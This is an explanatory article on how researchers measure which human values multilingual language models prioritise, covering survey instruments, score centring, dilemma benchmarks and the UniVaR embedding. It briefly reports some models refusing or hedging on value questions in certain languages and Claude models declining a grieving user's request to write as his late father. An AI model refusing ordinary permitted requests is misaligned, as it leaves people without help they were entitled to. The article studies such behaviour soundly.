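# Which human values multilingual language models prioritise, and how this changes with language

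## What are a language model's value priorities?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, answer questions in dozens of languages, and some of those questions have no neutral answer. Asked whether a grown child should follow a parent's wish about a career, a model might reply that the choice belongs to the person who will spend forty years doing the work. It might also reply that parents have given up a lot for their children and often see further ahead than a twenty-two-year-old, so a son or daughter should refuse them only for a serious reason. Both replies are sensible, and no fact would settle which is right. The first puts personal autonomy ahead of family duty, and the second does the reverse. Researchers who study the values of language models want to know which value a model tends to put first on such questions, and whether that changes when the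 question is in Arabic, Chinese or Spanish.

*High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a question "value-eliciting" if its answer depends on what one values, and not only on facts or skill. The trolley problem, which asks whether a bystander should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, is a clear example. An arithmetic problem is not value-eliciting, because its answer depends on the ability to calculate. Many everyday questions depend on both facts and values. Someone choosing between two jobs, for example, needs to know what each job pays and to decide how much pay matters.

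### Expressed values, priorities and profiles

An expressed value is a consideration that a model's output treats as worth pursuing, either by stating it or by acting on it. The term does not imply that the model holds the value in any deeper sense. A single reply can express several values. For example, "It is your life, but hear your parents out" expresses both autonomy and respect for parents, but gives little indication of which the model would prioritise if the parents did not change their minds.

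A value priority is the weight a language model gives one value relative to others. It can show up in a ranking, in a choice between two courses of action, or in scores that a researcher has adjusted to bring out differences. A value profile is a model's full set of scores on a fixed list of values or on a few axes.

Priority has to be relative because endorsement is cheap. A model that rates every value as very important has ranked none of them. People do something similar. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, notes that some respondents call nearly everything highly important while others stay near the middle of the scale, and he regards a correction for this as critical when comparing people or groups. One correction is centring, which subtracts a respondent's average rating from each of that respondent's ratings. Here are three invented models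 that rate four values from 1 to 6:

| | Independence | Helpfulness | Obedience | Wealth | Average | Centred scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Model B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | +2, +1, −1, −2 |
| Model C | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | +2, +1, −1, −2 |

Models B and C rate every value differently from each other but have identical priorities. Model A rates obedience higher than either, but has no priorities on this list. Centring discards the information that Model C gave lower ratings across the board. The centred scores also depend on which other values are on the list. If Model B rated a fifth value, such as honesty, at 6, its average would rise to 4.4 and its centred score for independence would drop from +2 to +1.6, even though its rating for independence had not changed.

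There is evidence that the relative weight people give their values matters to how they act. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, reports a game in which 90 participants in Israel each divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Cooperating meant giving up a little and passing on as much as the rules allowed. Among players who rated benevolence above the sample's median and power below it, 87% cooperated. For each of the other three combinations of ratings, including high ratings for both values, the rate was between 35% and 43%. A high rating for benevolence went with a high rate of cooperation only when players gave the opposing value, power, a low rating.

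Average value priorities follow a broadly similar order in most societies, so a group or model that puts benevolence near the top may be doing what nearly everyone does. Its priorities therefore also need to be compared with this common order. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, use data from Singapore and the United States to show how this comparison changes the interpretation of a group's priorities.

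### Lists of human values

Studies of language models usually rely on a list of values designed for people. These lists differ in what they measure and, more problematically, in whether they describe individuals or countries.

Milton Rokeach, an American psychologist, compiled 18 terminal values, which are end states worth attaining, and 18 instrumental values, which are ways of behaving. Hollen, in a thesis written within Rokeach's framework, describes a value system as a ranking of a person's values by importance. Respondents to Rokeach's questionnaire accordingly rank each set from most to least important, so they must place one of "independent" and "obedient", both instrumental values, above the other. The scores describe individuals, although Rokeach also hoped to compare countries. Schwartz (1994) quotes Rokeach's aim that the values be "reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable",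 and his admission that nobody could yet claim they were. Schwartz criticises the list for omitting tradition and power.

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, built his theory of basic values to fill such gaps. It defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derived ten of them from what people need as organisms, what social interaction requires and what groups need to survive:

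- self-direction (independent thought and action)
- stimulation (novelty and challenge)
- hedonism (pleasure)
- achievement (success by social standards)
- power (status and control)
- security (safety and stability)
- conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others or break norms)
- tradition (respect for inherited customs and ideas)
- benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to)
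- universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature)

The theory arranges these values in a circle, with values that share a motive next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Schwartz (2022) summarises the circle with two axes, openness to change versus conservation and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. The career question falls almost exactly on the first axis, because Schwartz's items for self-direction include "choosing own goals" and his items for conformity, on the opposite side, include "honoring parents and elders". But a reply that favours the parents might appeal to their feelings (benevolence), the custom of a family trade (tradition) or a steady income (security) instead of conformity, so whoever scores the reply has to consider its reasons as well as its verdict.

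Schwartz measures the ten values in individuals with two questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate abstract items such as equality or pleasure as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person, for instance someone for whom "thinking up new ideas and being creative" is important, and asks how much the respondent resembles that person. Samples from 67 nations support the circular structure, though a few of the ten values did not separate cleanly on the portrait version in a subsample of Black South Africans and a sample of twelve-year-old Ugandan girls. This evidence comes from people, and a model's answers may not show the same oppositions. Schwartz (2012) later refined the theory, so some newer studies use nineteen narrower values. *Schwartz Value Theory* (2015) outlines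 his separate theory of cultural values, which has three bipolar dimensions for comparing whole societies.

The World Values Survey (WVS) asks people about specific issues. It has interviewed people in many countries since the early 1980s, mainly face to face in their homes (WVS Indonesia). In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) gives a language model questions from the survey, including whether one believes in hell, whether abortion is ever justifiable, and how one weighs freedom against security. Between 2017 and 2022, the WVS and the European Values Study collected data from more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions (European Values Study, *new dataset versions*, 2024). The data include each person's answers, so researchers can study the spread of opinion within a country as well as the average.

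In the best-known summary of the survey, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use only national averages, plotting each country as a point on two axes. Together, the axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on ten survey indicators. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the first axis, traditional against secular-rational values, as the importance of religious doctrine in a society. It describes the second, survival against self-expression values, as the degree to which people plan their lives free of obligations to kin, which is very close to the subject of the career question but measured for a whole society.

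Schwartz is wary of inferring basic values from questions about particular issues. His example is an earlier four-item test by Inglehart, which sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and postmaterialists, who put self-expression and quality of life first. One item is the national goal of "fighting rising prices". Replacing it with "creating more jobs" substantially changes the number of materialists, and whether that number rises or falls depends on whether the country is suffering from inflation or unemployment. Respondents with the same underlying values can therefore be classified differently.

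The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede built a model of national cultures, which describes countries and not the individuals in them. He recounts in *The concept of culture*, published by BBVA OpenMind, how he began with more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries, tried for a long time to analyse them person by person, and found that they made much more sense once he compared national averages. The current version of his model scores countries from 0 to 100 on six dimensions:

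- power distance (how a society handles inequality)
- uncertainty avoidance (stress in the face of an unknown future)
- individualism against collectivism
- masculinity against femininity (how a society divides emotional roles between men and women)
- long-term against short-term orientation
- indulgence against restraint

The two career replies differ most clearly on individualism, and perhaps also on power distance, which correlates with respect for elders. But Hofstede warns against applying these scores to individuals, a mistake sociologists call the ecological fallacy. Survey answers that correlate across national averages usually do not correlate across individuals, and may even correlate in the opposite direction. A researcher who gives a model a Hofstede score is treating one program as a national sample, and should explain why.

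Cahyawijaya and colleagues object to all such lists for another reason. They argue that six, ten or nineteen dimensions will probably miss much of what a model's answers contain. They still compile 87 reference values from these lists, but use them only to generate questions. They then represent the answers with an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers that a trained program computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and the distance between two points measures how different the texts are. What counts as similar depends on the training. An embedding trained on topic would place the two career replies close together, since both discuss parents and jobs, whereas an embedding trained on values should place them far apart.

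### How one model comes to answer in many languages

Developers train a multilingual model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they use an enormous quantity of text in many languages to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. In tuning, they train it further on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models compare candidate answers, and adjust the model towards the kind the raters prefer.

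A multilingual model uses the same parameters for every language, so it can apply something it learned from English text when it answers in Swahili. But its predictions also depend on the words of the prompt, and people who write in Korean about parents and careers do not write the same things as people who write in Danish. Tuning can add further differences. Cahyawijaya and colleagues point out that both the crowd-sourced judgements and the effort developers put into preference training vary between languages. Neither training on text nor tuning forces a model to give the same answer when a question that elicits values is translated.

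### Language, culture and country

A difference between a model's Spanish and English answers is a difference between prompt languages, the languages used to ask the question. Calling it a difference between cultures is often wrong, because the speakers of a language seldom form a single cultural group. Hofstede defines culture as "the collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes one group of people from another, and the group may be a nation, a region, an occupation or a company.

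Countries that share a language can have different positions on the World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)*. Arabic is an official language in Morocco, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Qatar, but each is a separate point on the map. So are Mexico, Colombia, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay, and a question in Spanish could come from any of them or from Spain. English is the official language of Nigeria and Ghana, which the map places in its African-Islamic group, far from the United States. People in one country may also speak many languages, and Schwartz's portrait questionnaire needed eight to cover a representative sample of 3,123 South Africans.

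Even within one country and one language, people would answer the career question differently. Across 20 countries in the European Social Survey, Schwartz found that people with more years of education tended to give more weight to self-direction (a correlation of 0.19) and less to conformity (−0.22). These correlations are modest, but self-direction and conformity are the values at stake between the grown child and the parent.

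The developer's home country may also affect which values a model expresses. A company in California or Beijing may train a model that answers in Arabic, and its own staff may decide what counts as a good Arabic answer. If the Arabic answers stress autonomy, the cause could be the Arabic training text, the far larger amount of English training text, or the company's instructions to its raters.

Experiments can vary some of these factors while holding others fixed. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) studied cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match those of a stated human population. They wrote every prompt in English and varied the person the model had to play, including that person's country, for instance a female teacher from China. They then compared the replies with WVS answers from 14 countries, which interviewers had collected in local languages.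 Cahyawijaya and colleagues varied the language instead, translating the same questions into 25 languages. They treat each combination of model and language, such as ChatGPT in Chinese, as a separate source of values, but warn that asking a question in a culture's dominant language does not guarantee an accurate representation of that culture.

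## How do surveys and dilemmas measure a model's values?

Many researchers give a language model a questionnaire written for people. They choose the items, translate them, collect and score the model's answers, and compare the scores with human data. Others describe a situation in which two values conflict and record which one the model favours. Both methods produce numbers that are easy to compare across languages, but the numbers depend on the researchers' choices at every step.

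### Putting a questionnaire to a model

Some survey questions make no sense when put to a language model. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) used 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages. They left out questions about a particular country's political parties and about the respondent's health, life satisfaction or neighbourhood.

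Translation needs similar care. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents this version and the notes on its wording. One item describes a person for whom it is important "to get respect from others". A note explains that this means having respect, not deserving it. Another explains that "expensive" things cost a lot but are not necessarily luxuries. National teams translated the items and tested every version before use. A researcher who runs the English items through a translation program skips these checks and may mistake a bad translation for a difference in values.

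A single answer from a model is weak evidence, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) put all 57 items of a Schwartz questionnaire in one prompt and told six models to answer from 1 to 6 without explanation. They ran each kind of prompt 300 times at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness, and 300 times at 0.7.

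A researcher who can see a model's internal probabilities does not need so many repetitions. Johnson worked this way with PaLM, a Google model from 2022. Her method takes the probability that the model assigns to each of a few fixed answers and rescales these probabilities to add up to 100%. It averages the results over several paraphrases of the question, since wording can shift the answer, and then corrects for the model's general leaning towards some answers. If "important" has a probability of 0.30 and "not important" 0.10, rescaling turns these into 75% and 25%. The other 0.60 belongs to replies that were not on the list, perhaps hedges or refusals, and the rescaled figures do not show this.

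### Why researchers centre the scores

Each value in a Schwartz questionnaire has two or more items, and its raw score is their average rating. Centring these scores can reverse a comparison between languages. The invented scores below are for one model that answers eight items, two per value, in two languages. A rating of 6 means "very much like me".

| | Self-direction | Conformity | Benevolence | Power | Average |
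| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, raw | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Spanish, raw | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| English, centred | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Spanish, centred | +0.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 | 0 |

The model's raw score for conformity is half a point higher in Spanish than in English, but its scores are a full point higher in Spanish on average. Relative to the other values, conformity and self-direction are less important in Spanish, and only power is more important.

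Centring subtracts the same number from every score in a questionnaire, so it does not change the order of values within a single complete questionnaire. It matters when researchers compare how strong a priority is across languages or models, or combine questionnaires with missing answers. If a model skips the conformity items only in runs where it rates everything else highly, its average raw score for conformity will be too low.

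GESIS recommends raw scores for studying how values relate to one another, such as in factor analysis. Centred scores sum to zero, so when one value goes up at least one other must go down, and some of the apparent opposition between values would come from subtracting each person's average. Centring remains standard for measuring priorities. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) takes profiles from 959 people in the United States and expresses each value relative to the person's own average, so that models can try to adapt to them.

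Rozen and colleagues centred their models' scores, ranked the 19 values and compared the order with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, but very low for GPT-4 with the bare questionnaire. Because most societies rank the values in a similar order, a high correlation does little to show which society a model resembles.

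Rozen and colleagues also checked whether the models' values formed Schwartz's circle. They placed the 19 values on a plane, with values that rose and fell together close to each other, and measured the mismatch with the human layout. For GPT-4 at temperature 0, the mismatch was 0.92 with the bare questionnaire and 0.23 when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with one particular priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Given that priority, the models also rated neighbouring values higher and opposite ones lower. So they could reproduce how human values relate to each other when asked to answer as a particular person, but this is not evidence that they have such a structure without an assigned role. The researchers conclude that the models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities.

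### Comparing two sets of answers

Rankings work well for lists of values, but for single survey questions, researchers often compare the distribution of a model's answers with a population's. A common measure of similarity is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two.

Take the question "Should a grown child follow a parent's wish about a career?" with four possible answers. All the numbers here are invented:

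| | Always | Usually | Seldom | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Country A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Country B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Midpoint of model and Country B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The calculation starts from the midpoint, which is the average of the two distributions. Write *p* for the model's share of an answer, *q* for the country's share and *m* for the midpoint. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

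½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

where Σ means adding up over the four answers, and an answer with a share of zero contributes nothing to its sum. The distance is the square root of the divergence.

For Country B, the model's sum is 0 − 0.100 + 0 + 0.565 = 0.465. The country's sum is 0.400 + 0.175 + 0 − 0.200 = 0.375. Adding half of each sum gives a divergence of 0.420, a distance of 0.648 and a similarity of 0.352. The same steps for Country A give a divergence of 0.099, a distance of 0.315 and a similarity of 0.685. On this question, the model is much closer to Country A. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity runs from 0, when the two distributions have no answer in common, to 1, when they are identical.

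A model scores lower if its answers vary less than the population's. A second model that always answers "never", the most popular answer in Country A, would have a similarity to Country A of 0.371, barely higher than the first model's similarity to Country B. A low score can therefore mean that the model favours a different answer from the population, or that it gives the population's most popular answer too consistently.

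The Jensen–Shannon distance also does not depend on the order of the answers. A model that always answers "never" has a similarity of 0 to a country where everyone answers "seldom", and also to one where everyone answers "always". For ordered answers, Wedgwood and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, "seldom" is one step away from "never" and "always" is three steps away.

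### Making values compete

A model can agree with every item on a questionnaire, but actions involve trade-offs between values. Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. A forced-choice dilemma reduces the trade-off to two values by offering two actions, each of which serves one value at the expense of the other.

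Suppose that over many dilemmas a model chooses autonomy over family duty 70% of the time, safety over autonomy 60% of the time, and safety over family duty 80% of the time. Averaging the rates at which the model chooses each value gives a ranking of safety (70%), autonomy (55%) and family duty (25%). A simple average favours values that are more often paired with ones the model rarely chooses, but a rating system like the one used for chess players can adjust for this.

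The ranking can still mislead. A model might prefer autonomy to duty, duty to safety and safety to autonomy. All three values could then have the same average, and no ranking would describe the model's choices. The model's choices also depend on the stakes. It will choose family duty more often if a parent is dying than if the parent wants help moving a sofa, so researchers need to test each pair of values in many different scenarios.

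### The stress test of model specifications

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. Zhang and colleagues wanted to find where principles conflict within a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. They noted that earlier sets of dilemmas used fewer than ten broad value categories. One of these sets, DailyDilemmas, contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas, in which models tended to put care above loyalty.

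The team drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Three models then wrote user requests that set the two values of a pair against each other. For each request, they also wrote two variants in which the user already leans towards one of the values. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the team had more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, which sets social equity against business effectiveness, the user asks whether an internet company that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge poorer communities less.

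Twelve models answered in their own words: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated step matched each reply to a point on the scale. Zhang and colleagues used this two-stage method because asking a model directly for a number often gives inconsistent results.

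They measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, which describes how widely the scores spread around their average. They calculate it for both values and keep the larger figure. The threshold for high disagreement is 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 and six score 2. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so any scenario that reaches the threshold has at least two models three or more points apart.

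Of about 300,000 distinct scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. On the pricing question, Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured lower prices for poorer communities, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Overall, Claude models expressed "ethical responsibility" more often than the others did. OpenAI's models more often expressed "efficiency and resource optimization", and Gemini and Grok more often expressed "emotional depth". Companies did not differ clearly in how often their models expressed business effectiveness, though some individual models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others.

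These last results are counts of values, not win rates from the dilemmas. Claude 4 Opus listed the values that each model expressed distinctively compared with the rest, and the team sorted these into 26 categories and counted them. The counts show how a model differs from the other eleven, so a value that all twelve put first might hardly appear.

The team also checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five failed the check in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another. Some of these cases exposed contradictions, such as an instruction to assume good intentions that clashes with a safety rule. The percentages are rough because the three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) add that the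 list of values leans towards those Claude expresses most and that Claude models did most of the judging. They also say that training data, not just gaps in specifications, may contribute to the differences between models.

### Dilemmas from Indonesian news

*Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a country's own list of values, whereas the stress test started from values from one company's model. Pancasila, Indonesia's official ideology, has five principles: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy and social justice. Some of these have only loose counterparts in Schwartz's theory. National unity, for example, overlaps with national security and social order, which Schwartz groups under security, but it is also a goal in its own right.

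The dilemmas come from the news portal Kompas. The team collected 279,362 headlines from 2024 and cut them to 9,155 by removing near-duplicates. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out 2,075 that suggested a dilemma and turned each article into a neutral scenario with a question and four possible actions. Two native speakers rejected 241 scenarios and had 121 revised, which left 1,834. 185 Indonesians from eight regions then answered the questions, with five people answering each one.

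The team put the questions to 50 models in Indonesian and scored each model by the share of respondents who had chosen the same action. If three of the five people chose A, one chose B and one chose C, a model that answers A scores 0.6 and a model that answers B scores 0.2. Guessing at random would average 0.25. Always choosing the most popular answer would average 0.616, the highest score possible. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.515 and matched the most popular answer 73% of the time. (The abstract puts all the models below 0.5 and 72%, but several results are slightly higher.)

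Supryadi and colleagues interpret these scores as a substantial misalignment with Indonesian preferences, but their own figures make the gap look smaller. If the most popular answer averages 61.6% among five people, then two of those people chosen at random agreed at most 49% of the time. GPT-5.4 therefore agreed with a typical respondent more often than the respondents agreed with one another. Chance also accounts for part of the maximum score of 0.616. Even if Indonesians as a whole were split evenly over the four actions, any five of them would give at least one action two votes, or 40%, and no model could predict which one.

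Larger models generally scored higher, and extra training on Indonesian or Southeast Asian text helped a little. Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model built on Google's Gemma 2, scored 0.490, compared with 0.484 for Gemma 2. Scores were lowest and most varied for religion and unity, although GPT-5.4 and a few other large models did well on religion. But Indonesians also agreed with each other least on unity, which limits how many of them a model can match.

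The local instrument adds conflicts that Indonesians read about, with Indonesian answers to compare. However, it is only partly local, because GPT-4o selected the conflicts and wrote the options. The Indonesian proofreaders never saw the dilemmas that GPT-4o failed to recognise in headlines.

### What closed formats miss

A model's score on a multiple-choice test can reflect its ability to follow instructions as well as its values. Supryadi and colleagues limited replies to a few tokens and looked for a letter from A to D. With the plain prompt, the smallest Qwen 3.5 model scored 0.012, far below random guessing. Most likely, it seldom produced a usable letter, since unusual values could hardly explain such a low score.

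Refusals cause a similar problem. Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions where a model refused or hedged. With no country named in the prompt, this left 99.7% of the questions for GPT-5.4 but only 85.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had high refusal rates in certain languages. If a model refuses questions about religion in one language but answers them in another, its average scores in the two languages cover different questions. A refusal also expresses a value. In the stress test, a grieving user asked for a letter in the voice of their late father, and three Claude models offered sympathy but declined to write as him. Their stated reason was a concern about boundaries, which a choice between "comfort" and "honesty" would have hidden.

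Models can also be less decisive in free answers than in forced choices. When Supryadi and colleagues removed the four options, most models proposed a collaborative solution meant to satisfy everyone, often in more than 75% of their replies. Human answers were spread more evenly over confrontation, compromise, avoidance and accommodation. But the people had picked from written options, so the format may explain some of the difference.

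A fixed list also limits which values a survey can detect. Claude models stand out for "intellectual integrity" in the stress test, but the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire has no item of its own for that value, so a model that strongly prioritises it would get the same profile as one that does not.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares a model's questionnaire scores with the probability that it would produce particular replies to realistic requests. Each request comes with five prewritten replies, which researchers linked to particular values or personality traits using ratings from 681 people. This is closer to ordinary use than asking a model to rate itself from 1 to 6, but the model did not write the replies. When the researchers added ten replies that the model had written and ranked all fifteen by probability, the most probable prewritten reply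 typically came fourth.

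## How does UniVaR compare values in free text?

When a model answers in its own words, it is not limited to a researcher's options, but researchers then need a way to compare the answers. Cahyawijaya and colleagues do this with an embedding called UniVaR, short for Universal Value Representation. Their first version, from April 2024, covered 12 languages. The final version, published at the NAACL computational linguistics conference in 2025, covers 25 and adds most of the tests described below.

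UniVaR computes one embedding for a question and a model's answer together. Its training data are labelled only with the model that gave each answer and the language it used, not the values it expresses. Training makes the embeddings similar for answers from the same model and language. The researchers then interpret the distance between two such sources as a difference in values. Most doubts about UniVaR concern this interpretation.

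### From 87 values to a million answers

For each of the researchers' 87 reference values, GPT-4 wrote 50 short scenarios that people from different regions might respond to differently. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, turned these into questions. The researchers checked the questions by hand and kept 4,296 of the expected 4,350. Mixtral then paraphrased each one four times, which brought the total to 21,480. One question is whether it is better to share credit for a success or take all of it. Another is whether a company needs to monitor its staff's online activity to get good results.

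The translation program NLLB translated the questions into the other languages, and each model answered in the languages it supports. NLLB then translated the questions and answers into English. Without this step, the embedding could have learned to group Korean answers together just because they were in Korean.

Eight of the 15 models supplied answers for training. Based on the languages listed for each model, they form 42 model–language pairs. At 21,480 question–answer pairs each, that makes 902,160, close to the million that Cahyawijaya and colleagues report. They kept the other seven models, including ChatGPT and LLaMA 2, for testing. These add 73 model–language pairs, for a total of 115, but the paper reports 127. (One of the 115 is Aya in Turkish, a language missing from the paper's list of 25.) The discrepancy has little effect on the results, since random guessing would identify the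 right pair about 0.8% of the time with 127 pairs and 0.9% with 115. According to the same list, the training answers came from only 12 languages. The others, including Korean, Russian and Swahili, appear only in the tests.

Translating everything into English removes the foreign words but not every trace of the original language. Linguists call the traces that translation leaves in a text "translationese". The questions are translated out of English and back, so "Should I follow my father's wish?" might return from one language as "Must I obey my father's desire?" and from another unchanged (an invented example). English questions and answers are not translated at all. Translation quality also varies by language. On ChrF++, which scores the overlap between a translation and a reference version from 0 to 100, NLLB gets 71.3 from Portuguese into English, 55.1 from Japanese and 33.9 from Quechua.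 An embedding that learns to recognise where an answer came from could use these traces, even though they have nothing to do with values.

### What UniVaR is meant to keep

Cahyawijaya and colleagues assume that some factors behind a model's parameters determine which values the model expresses, while others determine everything else, such as wording and grammar. In simplified notation,

θ = φ(*v*, *o*),

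where θ is the full set of parameters, *v* the value factors, *o* the other factors, and φ an unknown function that combines them. Whether models really have such separable value factors is a question for a later section. Nobody knows how to undo φ and recover *v*, and the developers of closed models do not release θ at all. The researchers therefore try to learn about *v* from the answers. They look for an embedding *Z* that maximises

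I(*v*; *Z*) − H(*Z*).

The first term, mutual information, measures how much knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the value factors. The second, entropy, measures how much information the embedding contains in total. Subtracting the entropy is supposed to penalise information unrelated to values.

Taken literally, the formula would rate an embedding that gives every text the same numbers as optimal, even though it contains no information. Mutual information equals H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *v*), where the second term is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once *v* is known. Subtracting H(*Z*) leaves −H(*Z* | *v*), which cannot be greater than zero if the embedding has a finite number of possible values, and an embedding that is the same for every text reaches zero. The formula is best read as a statement of the aim, since the training uses a different objective.

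That objective compares two sets of questions and answers from the same model–language pair, called views. In the first version of their paper, the researchers liken views to photographs of one face from different angles. Someone who sees many of them can learn the face, which stays the same, and ignore the lighting. Similarly, an embedding trained to capture what two sets of answers share should represent the model's values and not the wording. The training maximises I(*Z*₁; *Z*₂), the mutual information between the embeddings of the two views.

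This works only if the views share the model's values and very little else. The researchers give the example of a model answering two versions of the trolley problem. They argue that it would make the same moral judgement both times but phrase the two answers independently, so the embedding would discard the phrasing. But models often reuse phrasing. Many chat assistants repeatedly open with the same disclaimer or end with the same advice to consult a professional. The final version of the paper acknowledges that the embedding will keep any irrelevant information the views share.

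The researchers also assume that one view contains nearly all the information about the model's values. But in the main version of UniVaR, each view contains only one to five questions. If one view consists of a question about smoking marijuana and the other of a question about ambition, the model's answers could well express different values. The researchers say that a single question cannot elicit the whole range. Both answers would still come from the same model and share any habits it has.

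### How the training compares answers

UniVaR starts from an existing embedding model, Nomic Embed v1, which has 137 million parameters and can process long texts. Training adjusts it with a formula called the InfoNCE loss. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and this one is low when the embedding of a view is more similar to the other view from the same source than to views from other sources. For a batch of *B* pairs of views, the loss is

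L = −(1/*B*) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ].

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the first view of pair *i* and the second view of pair *j*, so sᵢᵢ is the similarity between two views that belong together. The temperature τ controls how much weight the formula gives to differences in similarity. (It is unrelated to the temperature that makes a model's answers more or less random.)

Suppose a batch contains three pairs of views, and the first view comes from the model SeaLLM in Vietnamese. The similarities below are invented, and the temperature is 1.

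| Second view | Similarity | Exponential | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeaLLM in Vietnamese | 0.8 | 2.226 | 48.9% |
| Mistral in French | 0.2 | 1.221 | 26.8% |
| Aya in Arabic | 0.1 | 1.105 | 24.3% |

The matching view has 48.9% of the total, so the loss for this term is −ln 0.489, or about 0.72. If all three similarities were equal, its share would be a third and the loss would be 1.10. At a temperature of 0.1, the similarities in the table would give a loss of about 0.003, because a lower temperature magnifies the differences between them. The full loss is the average over all terms in the batch.

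Unlike the earlier formula, this one does not reward an embedding that gives every text the same numbers, since all the similarities would then be equal. The loss also gives a lower bound of log *B* − L on the mutual information I(*Z*₁; *Z*₂). If every term in the batch of three had a loss of 0.72, the views would share at least 1.10 − 0.72 = 0.38 units of information. But the bound applies to shared information of any kind, so a habit of opening with "As an AI assistant" would count towards it just as much as a preference for autonomy.

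The training batches also have a small flaw. Each contains 64 pairs of views, but the training data covers only 42 combinations of model and language, so some pairs in every batch must come from the same combination as another pair. The formula as printed treats them as if they came from different combinations, which makes the training signal noisier.

### Identifying who answered

Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested how well UniVaR could identify which model and language an answer came from. They call each model–language pair a "value ID". Mixtral wrote the test questions from items in four collections that the team had not used in training: Schwartz's revised portrait questionnaire, the World Values Survey, the GLOBE survey of culture and leadership in 62 societies, and ValuePrism, a large set of situations with related values, rights and duties. All 15 models answered the questions, and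 NLLB again translated everything into English.

The researchers left UniVaR unchanged during the test and identified the source of each answer in two ways. The nearest-neighbour method finds the 50 labelled answers whose embeddings are closest to the new answer's and picks their most common source. The linear method trains a simple classifier on the embeddings to rank the possible sources. Its ranking counts as correct if the right source comes first or, in more lenient versions, in the top five or ten.

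| | Nearest neighbours | Linear, first | Linear, top five | Linear, top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 0.78% | 0.78% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Nomic Embed v1 | 1.03% | 7.11% | 21.95% | 33.29% |
| LaBSE | 4.03% | 11.76% | 32.16% | 47.48% |
| UniVaR | 20.37% | 18.67% | 45.75% | 61.70% |

LaBSE, a multilingual sentence embedding, was the best of the ordinary embeddings. UniVaR is five times as accurate as LaBSE with nearest neighbours, but less than twice as accurate with the linear method. This suggests that ordinary embeddings contain a fair amount of information about the source of an answer, which a classifier can learn to extract, but that the closest texts are usually close for another reason, probably because they share a topic. UniVaR's training moved answers from the same source closer together. Nomic Embed, whose nearest-neighbour accuracy was only 1.03%, is the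 fairest comparison because UniVaR is the same model with extra training.

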